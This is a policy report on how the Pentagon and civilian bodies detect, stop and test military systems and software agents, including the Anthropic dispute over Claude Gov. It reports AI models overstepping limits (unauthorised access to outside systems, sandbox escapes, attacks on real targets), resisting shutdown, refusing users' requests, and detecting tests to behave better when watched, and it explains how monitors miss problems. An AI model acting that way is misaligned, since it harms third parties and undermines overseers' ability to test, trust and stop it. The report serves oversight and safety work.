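Outsiders will find these questions harder to check. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon called "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, discovered the removal and has republished the reports. The original files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew their addresses. Viewing the oversight list now requires a government access card, according to DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), so the public cannot look up whether the office oversees a particular drone boat.

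### Who answers for uncrewed systems

In March 2025, shortly before the boat trials, GAO found in a secret audit that unclear responsibilities for autonomous systems were causing confusion in the Navy. The public version, *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), adds that later in 2025 the Navy put one portfolio executive in charge of buying these systems.

The Pentagon then began to centralise management of uncrewed systems above the Navy. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had created a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems in a memorandum made public around the start of July. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up all the services' adoption of drones and robots. "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale," he said (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare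 Command*).

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get it running. The team's chief executive, Owen West, is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which acquired technology for the 2025 boat tests. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November that sets dates for nominating a commander and for discussing the command's powers with Congress. According to the memorandum, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no law.

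The memorandum says the command's mission is to rapidly build and sustain cost-effective uncrewed systems. Testing appears in neither the mission nor the published deadlines, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced who will independently test the command's systems. Existing rules should still apply, including the AI manual's requirement to measure how well crews react to unexpected behaviour. But some fast-track programmes fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests.

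### Letting the buyer judge the stop

A command that both buys and operates drones would have more reason to care about a faulty stop than an office that only signs contracts, because its own people would be on the tow boats. It could also collect incident reports from every unit and suspend use of the whole fleet if they showed a pattern, though it would have to do this while under orders to deliver quickly.

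Deciding which trials count poses a greater risk than outright cheating. Suppose a boat stops in time in only 90% of cases. The patrol drone's test, which allows one failure in 46 trials, would pass it less than 5% of the time. Now suppose the buying office may excuse up to three failures without repeating those trials, perhaps because the sea was rough, an operator pressed the wrong key or a radio was badly installed. Even if each excuse is sincere, the boat can now pass with as many as four failures, and its chance of passing rises to about 51%.

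DOT&E's record suggests that outside judgement changes results. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2024, it found only 89 of 167 systems fully effective in operational use, although most had spent years in development under offices that wanted them to succeed. Those offices may already have known about some of the problems, so the figure does not measure how many they missed.

A buying office can still run most of the tests. For a stop function, someone outside the programme would need to set the pass criteria in advance, decide which failures to excuse and have direct access to the raw data. DOT&E, which had eight civilian posts for all naval warfare in January 2026, could do this for only a few boats. The services' own operational test agencies could take on more of this work, provided the officer who signs off the results does not report to the commander waiting for the boats.

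## Language-model agents at the Pentagon and the dispute with Anthropic

Any of the Pentagon's three million staff can now build an AI agent, a program that uses a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task in several steps. By June 2026 they had built hundreds of thousands of agents. During the same months the department was fighting two lawsuits from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The dispute began because Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses of Claude. The lawsuits produced detailed public evidence on who can stop or change a model once the military has it.

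### What the agents do

The department launched GenAI.mil, its AI platform, in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. In March 2026 Google added a tool called Agent Designer. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a way to build custom agents for unclassified work. Users need no coding experience. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists typical tasks such as writing reports after an operation, turning images into memos, and building apps that analyse financial data. Staff can share a finished agent with their team for "immediate deployment".

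In under five weeks, Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents and ran them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is only about 11 sessions per agent, so many were probably experiments. By late June, 1.6 million people had used the platform, according to the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2026). On 31 August the department announced it was adding military versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

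In most of these examples, an agent reads information and produces a draft, which leaves someone time to check it, but the volume of sessions makes checking harder. If, hypothetically, one session in 1,000 had gone wrong, staff would have had to catch about 31 faulty sessions a day in those first five weeks. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce* reported that only about 26,000 people had completed AI training, compared with 1.2 million users.

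The department is also trying AI on decisions that are harder to reverse. In October 2026 the Deputy Secretary ordered a small trial of AI tools that help decide how information should be classified. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for decisions that designated officials have made until now, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The Pentagon did not immediately identify the models involved. Josh Wallin of CNAS thought automation could reduce over-classification, but worried that the system might mislabel a sensitive document and that nobody would notice before someone shared it. A stop function is of limited use here because switching off the system would not retrieve a secret that had already reached an ally's computers.

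### Rules for monitoring and stopping them

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set out the department's AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" requires every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

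That clause limits what a vendor can forbid, and the department can still set stricter limits itself. But a use can be lawful without having been tested. A lawyer could approve an agent that sorts intelligence reports without knowing how often it overlooks an important one.

An instruction that took effect on 8 September is more specific. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. If an agent rewrote the patrol drone's lost-link timer, for example, someone would have to approve the new code. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. If one version wrote faulty code, those records would help engineers find all the code it had written or changed.

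The instruction also requires each part of the department to work out the risks of its own AI tools, check before deployment that its performance benchmarks and safeguards are sufficient, and monitor the benchmarks continuously afterwards.

Suppose a supply clerk shares an agent that drafts orders, and it starts ordering boxes of screws when units ask for single screws. The instruction may not cover a homemade agent like this one. If it does, the clerk's organisation should have a benchmark for correct orders and should be monitoring the agent. Those requirements would define misbehaviour and partly determine who notices it. Harper's account does not mention who may suspend an agent, what happens to orders it has already drafted, or how to test that suspending it works. The department's manual for operational testers does not answer these questions either, because it excludes generative AI.

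### The two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon did not object to these limits when it started using the models.

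The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans.

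On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

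In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier designation under one of those laws. The designations were dated 3 March, and on 4 March the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic filed lawsuits in California and Washington.

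### Who can stop or change a deployed model

Michael had justified the designations in a four-page memorandum. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the evidence contradicted this and that the government had not disputed it. As Judge Lin describes the process, a Claude Gov model reaches the military in four steps:

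1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or one of its main contractors.
2. The department and the companies that run its cloud servers test the model on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.
3. The approved model runs without changing. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
4. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

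Control therefore depends on where the model runs. In the table below, the middle column follows largely from who operates the servers.

| Where Claude runs | Who can switch it off | How Anthropic can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial service | Anthropic, or an agency that blocks its own access | Training, new versions and safeguards that can step in during use |
| Government cloud run by a partner company | The department or the partner | Training, and new versions that the department tests first |
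| Classified network | The department or its contractor | Training, and new versions that the department tests first |

These findings apply only to Claude. A vendor that also ran the cloud servers might be able to switch off its own model, whereas Anthropic could not reach Claude.

The government later changed its argument. In court papers it conceded that access to a running model was not its "true concern". It worried instead that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version.

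That worry is harder to dismiss because Anthropic's influence over Claude Gov, like a drone's lost-link logic, needs no live connection. Testing can catch common problems. If Claude made no improper refusals across 2,995 representative prompts, the formula used for flight termination systems would give 95% confidence that it improperly refuses fewer than one in 1,000. But if each of GenAI.mil's 1.1 million early agent sessions had contained one such prompt, that rate would still allow up to 1,100 improper refusals. A saboteur could also make such refusals depend on a phrase so rare that no tester would try it.

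But the same is true of any company's model. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Judge Lin concluded that the only factor specific to Anthropic was the department's loss of trust in it.

Because Anthropic is cut off from the running model, it also cannot notice misbehaviour. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The monitor could therefore help the government detect unintended consequences, as the governable principle requires, but it could help avoid them only if someone read the scores in time to act.

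Some civilian agencies switched Claude off quickly after the President's order. The Office of Personnel Management said it had blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But Trump allowed the military six months, and a Pentagon memorandum gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Although the armed services could deactivate Claude at any time, this suggests that they had not prepared a fallback for some of the work it was doing.

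### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to pause the other designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

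| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because the government gave no proper notice before acting | Yes, because it gave prompt notice and a chance to respond |
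| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The courts also weighed the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Judge Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem.

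The appeals court also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The court found that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Judge Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use to a software supplier, but nobody showed that the company had tried to stop it. Amodei then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

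The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The California law refers to "an adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American contractor arguing openly about a contract. The Washington law refers to a "person", which in the legal sense certainly includes the company. It also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's operation, a milder word than the California law's "subvert". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress had different threats in mind. According to Anthropic's brief, lawmakers were thinking of companies such as Kaspersky, a Russian software firm, and Huawei.

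The California ruling did not cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld. In early September, the government had argued that the actions at issue in the two cases were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic therefore remains barred from the department's contracts and subcontracts, while the California ruling protects it from the wider bans on federal agencies and military contractors. The government was expected to appeal against that ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

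*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

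Claude's work may still reach military systems indirectly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said in the California case that the designation there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. If the surviving designation has the same limit, contractors could use Claude to write code for systems that are not allowed to contain it. The Pentagon would then rely on the code reviews in its September instruction.

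### Who should decide what a model may do

The government's case holds even if Anthropic means well, because a commander who plans an operation around Claude needs to know beforehand that it will do the work. A refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. Claude's training reflects Anthropic's values, and testers cannot find every situation in which those values might make it refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no such power over a company's executives.

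This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that the department could do so. It is a weaker reason to label the company a security threat, particularly while the department was still using its product and negotiating a new contract.

Anthropic argued that a model's maker knows where the model fails. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare resembles an aircraft's operating envelope, since both rule out conditions in which the maker does not think the product works reliably. The company also argued that it had no technical means of enforcing the ban, and that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly instead of arguing in public.

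The comparison with an aircraft works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly because it thought the law was out of date. Congress normally decides whether a law is adequate. Even for weapons, the Pentagon has its own testers and, under Directive 3000.09, its own approval process, so it could reasonably argue that it should set the operating limits itself. However, its manual for operational testers does not yet cover models like Claude.

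The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic wanted a say in individual operations. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. If Michael is right, the arrangement would have been impractical in fast combat, where even the invented Patriot crew's 16 seconds were too long.

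The President's June memorandum has since barred vendors from controlling the off switch without the government's approval. According to the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov already met that standard when Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk.

Other vendors appear to have been more accommodating. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many suppliers who had never raised such concerns. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) lists agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to bring advanced models to classified networks. If the department followed its January strategy, these companies' contracts permit any lawful use.

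OpenAI's deal with the department may also include a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the layer, which the two had reportedly agreed on, as "safety theater". A rival's angry memo is weak evidence of what a contract contains, but if the layer can block requests and OpenAI operates it, OpenAI has more control over its model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

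## What military practice offers and lacks for software agents

The five questions about the coastal patrol drone also apply to an agent that works entirely through software. Such an agent can misbehave by buying the wrong goods or deleting the wrong files, and stopping it can leave its work half done. Military practice offers good ideas about limits and stop mechanisms, but less help with sorting through thousands of alerts or testing a system that may detect that it is being tested.

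| Case | What counts as misbehaviour | Who or what notices | Who or what may stop it | What happens next | How anyone tested the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | No rule covered a wrong classification | The crew | The crew or commanders | Launchers hold fire | Operational tests found one identification risk, which nobody corrected |
| Test ranges | Nearing a boundary | Range staff | The range safety officer | The vehicle crashes | Part by part, with checks before flight |
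| Directive 3000.09 | Breaking limits on time, area or other conditions | The weapon or its operator | The weapon or its operator | The attack ends or the operator gives new input | To "sufficient confidence", with no figure |
| US test manuals | Unexpected tasks, or leaving the operating envelope | Users and monitoring software | Not specified | An earlier version or a safer mode, for example | Testers time users' reactions, with no pass mark |
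| Britain's JSP 936 | Behaviour outside acceptable bounds | Monitoring at an "appropriate rate" | Not specified | Out of use until reviewed | No required speed or reliability |
| X-62A | Nearing any of 200 limits | A software monitor or the safety pilot | Either of them | The jet steadies and the pilot flies it | In flight, but the number of safety trips is not public |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Stopping or moving unexpectedly | People nearby | Not publicly known | Some idled and drifted, others kept moving | Nothing published |
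| Claude Gov | Disputed | A monitor that scores prompts, if staff read the scores | The department or its contractor | Staff need another tool | Tests cover the model's answers |

Misbehaviour is defined most clearly on the test ranges and in the X-62A, where it means approaching a limit that instruments can measure. Office work has few such limits, and a wrong order can look much like a right one, just as the Tornado met the Patriot computer's criteria for a missile.

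### Stopping a purchasing agent

Suppose the supply clerk's agent, which ordered boxes of screws when units wanted single ones, now buys all of a base's spare parts. It has credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the finance system and the suppliers' websites. It also runs three helper agents, each with its own login, to compare prices, place orders and chase late deliveries. The clerk then finds that a pallet of screws has been delivered to a workshop that asked for six.

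By then the agent has 40 faulty orders under way: 12 in a queue for the overnight run, eight awaiting payment, 15 with suppliers and five on lorries. Closing the agent's window would stop none of them. Disengaging it takes five steps:

1. Halt the main process, and turn off any software that restarts it automatically after a crash.
2. Revoke its credentials, so that no surviving copy can log in.
3. Cancel its queued jobs, including the 12 overnight orders.
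4. Stop the three helpers and revoke their logins too.
5. Go through the other 28 orders and reverse or complete each one.

If the clerk halts the main agent and then spends two minutes looking for the helpers, the helper that places orders can keep following the instructions it already has. Revoking all the logins at once prevents this, but then nobody can use the agent's login to cancel an order, so the base needs a separate account for cleaning up.

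The last step will probably take longest. Database engineers have a method for it, described by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and write in advance a compensating step, Cᵢ, to undo each step Tᵢ. If the job stops after Tⱼ, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁. Suppose an agent makes a purchase by reserving money, placing an order and paying. If it stops after placing the order, the software cancels the order and then releases the money.

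Compensation does not always restore the original position. A supplier may charge for cancelling, and someone has to send back any goods already on the lorries. The clerk may also prefer to complete an order if it contains a part that a grounded aircraft needs.

Once the agent has stopped, a clerk can take over and order by hand, but only if someone kept the units' original requests. Another option is to hand the work to a more limited system. Anthropic does this with Fable 5.2, a language model it released in November 2026. When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, a different Claude model answers it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer of these blocks than with the previous version. The reduction matters because needless switching annoys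 users, as the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system knew.

### Limits set in advance

Five minutes is a quick response for a clerk, who has to see a warning, open the records and decide what to do. An agent that takes two actions a second takes 600 more in that time. It would take 32 even in the 16 seconds that the hypothetical Patriot crew needed. If the three helpers work at the same speed, the four agents together take 2,400 actions in five minutes.

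Most of those actions are harmless, such as looking up a price. But if one in 20 places an order, and the average order costs $200, the main agent alone places 30 orders worth $6,000 before the clerk stops it.

A spending cap limits the loss however slowly the clerk reacts. It works like the limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09. If a cap of $1,000 an hour resets on the hour, the agent could spend $1,000 just before ten o'clock and another $1,000 just after. If each of the four agents has its own cap, they could spend $8,000 in those few minutes. One cap shared by all four agents and applied to any 60-minute period would prevent both problems.

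The agent's operating envelope could also list approved suppliers, types of goods and normal quantities. The finance system should enforce these limits, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions may not match what the agent can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The testers could have found the mistake by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment before the test began.

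The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately enabled internet access for a July 2026 exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but concluded that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

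Even within a well-enforced envelope, an agent can make foolish purchases. It could order far too many screws from an approved supplier, at a price below the cap, without breaking any limit. A rule that holds any order for ten times a unit's usual quantity would catch this mistake, but only if someone had thought to write it. The conditions an agent will meet are also harder to list than a drone's, because the agent reads whatever suppliers and colleagues write to it.

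### A stop outside the agent

A flight termination system has its own receiver and power supply. The closest equivalent for the purchasing agent is a stop in the systems it depends on, such as the server that issues its credentials and the finance system that releases money. A stop button inside the agent's own program could fail along with it, as the Fire Scout's lost-link routine did. Some researchers have also found that models can resist shutdown in tests, which is another reason for a stop that works even if the model resists.

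This independence is easy to lose. If someone gives the agent administrator rights to save time, the agent could restore its own access, perhaps while trying to fix what looks like a technical fault. If all four agents shared one login, they would be quicker to stop, but the records would no longer show which agent placed an order.

Revoking a credential does not always take effect at once. Many services use access tokens, which are temporary keys that a server issues to a program. According to RFC 7009, the 2013 internet standard for revoking them, a service may be able to accept some kinds of token without checking with the server that issued them. Such a token can keep working until it expires, unless the two systems have another way to communicate. An agent whose token has ten minutes left can take another 1,200 actions. A token that lasts one minute allows at most 120, but the agent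 then needs a new one every minute, and all the base's agents will stop if the issuing server fails.

### Is software easier to stop than a weapon?

Software agents are in several ways easier to disengage than military systems. An agent does not fall to the ground when someone cuts its power, as an aircraft would, and an administrator can revoke its access remotely. Central logs can record what it did, and many of its actions can be reversed.

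Testing the stop is also much faster for software agents than for military systems. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 successful stops. Testers could run 20 copies of the purchasing agent in a simulated office and stop each one once a minute, which would take two and a half hours. They would have to vary the timing, the queue and what the helpers were doing.

Central logs allowed Anthropic to search for more incidents like its four. Software scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But an earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, so Anthropic did not discover a January incident until August. Logs are useful only if someone searches the right ones, and searching them afterward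 cannot stop an incident that has already happened.

Reversibility is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody can unsend an email, and a bank may not return a payment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the event from safeguards that block an action. The base could likewise let the agent draft orders freely and check a sample later, but block large payments until a person approves them.

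An organisation can also come to depend on an agent that it is technically able to stop, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

### A thousand alerts a day

Before anyone can stop an agent, someone has to notice a problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use a second language model as a monitor, which reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor's findings can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

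Suppose a large organisation's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and ten of them go wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real, or one in 112. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 84 hours, more than a full working day for ten people. One of the ten bad runs raises no alert. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good run in 11,000.

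A second monitor could check whatever the first one flags. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, about eight real alerts and ten false ones remain, which one person could check in an hour and a half. About two bad runs a day would go unnoticed, instead of one. But monitors built on similar models may make similar mistakes. If the second also flags half of the first one's false alerts, 500 false alerts remain. Flight termination systems have the same weakness when one fault can disable both channels.

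Reducing false alarms can also make a monitor miss real cases. AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor for cheating to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that staff had found by hand, but still described its results as lower-bound estimates.

The organisation can treat some alerts as more urgent than others. If one run in 50 reaches a payment, and false alerts are spread evenly across runs, about 20 of the 1,000 false alerts a day involve payments. Software could hold those payments until someone has reviewed them, since without a hold they would often go through before even a fast reviewer could step in. The other 980 alerts could be reviewed later.

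### Operators, testers and retests

Operator training transfers well to office agents, and drills would be cheap to run. A trainer could plant a wrong order without warning on a busy afternoon and record how long the clerk takes to notice it. The drill would also show whether the clerk can find all three helpers and feels entitled to stop them. Offices should repeat it regularly because of the lapses in attention that Hawley described.

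The military's independent testing is harder to copy. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, assessed how far the model could automate AI research. METR (2026) discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit its draft summary before METR approved the final text. DOT&E, by contrast, reports independently to the Secretary of Defense.

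Developers can also refuse testers access. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), although AISI did test version 5.2. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers who do get access are struggling with the pace of new releases and the rising cost of computing power.

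The buyer of an agent has more control than these disputes suggest. The base owns the credentials, the finance system and the mechanism for stopping the agent, so it can bring in its own testers to check them without asking the model's developer.

Retesting depends on knowing what has changed. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current testing assumes a frozen model, and notes that developers disclose little about how often they update theirs. A base that rents a commercial model could ask in its contract for a fixed version, as the Pentagon has with Claude Gov, or at least for notice of updates.

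The model is only one part of the agent, however. Suppose engineers give the purchasing agent a new tool for setting up monthly deliveries. The old stop would still halt all four agents and clear the queue, and the old tests would pass, but the supplier would keep sending screws every month. The loitering munition that could not abort from its new "re-attack" state had a similar fault. Testers would have to set up a monthly delivery, stop the agent and check that the delivery was also cancelled.

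### Agents that notice tests

How quickly a drone stops depends on its speed, its weight, the wind and its software, none of which changes during a test, even if the crew guesses that one is coming. A machine can contain software that recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, and ran more cleanly during emissions tests, a practice regulators exposed in 2015. But someone had to write that software, whereas a language model can infer from the wording of a task that it is probably in a test, even if nobody designed it to.

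AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

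Considering the possibility of a test is not the same as acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure the connection in automated audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to review each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that scored at least 6:

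| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

As cheema objects, these figures do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so it is hard to know how far to discount Anthropic's other results. For example, Anthropic tested whether models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Test awareness might explain part of that improvement, but probably not most of it, since Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% of scenarios and was less aware of being tested.

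A small outside experiment did find that a model behaved differently when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, then repeated it with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, so testing only with the line would have underestimated the rate without it almost fivefold. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The task was also an obvious trap, unlike most office work.

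Suppose, as an extreme example, that the purchasing agent misbehaves in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. Only 40 of 1,000 test runs would then show its ordinary behaviour, and testers would expect to see two failures instead of 50. If they ran 2,995 tests without a failure, only about 120 of those runs would be informative. By the formula used for flight termination systems, 120 runs without a failure would support a reliability of about 97.5%, not 99.9%.

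In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

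Testers can avoid part of the problem by testing the stop separately from the model's behaviour. Testing whether a credential can be revoked is much like testing a drone's brakes, because the server will refuse the old credential whatever the agent has inferred. Finding out how often the agent will need stopping is harder. Testers could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and compare both sets of results with logs of real work.

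### Civilian rules on stopping agents

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, a purchasing agent that followed the code would leave an urgent order unplaced if the spending cap blocked it, rather than split the order between two accounts. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Because the code depends on the model obeying it, an organisation would still need a way to stop the agent that works from outside it.

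The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the duty on the people overseeing a system. Under Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The governable principle has no equivalent of the "safe state" requirement, which would oblige the purchasing agent's designers to plan for half-finished orders.

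Article 26 of the Act also goes further than Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936 in specifying who must act. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. However, an agent that buys screws would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time or minimum reliability.

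In the United States, the closest civilian equivalent to the Pentagon's requirement is NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). In similar wording, it calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and for organisations to assign responsibility for doing so. In early 2026, NIST began work on standards for agents, including how to identify an agent and control what it may access. Such standards could make it easier to find and revoke every helper's login.

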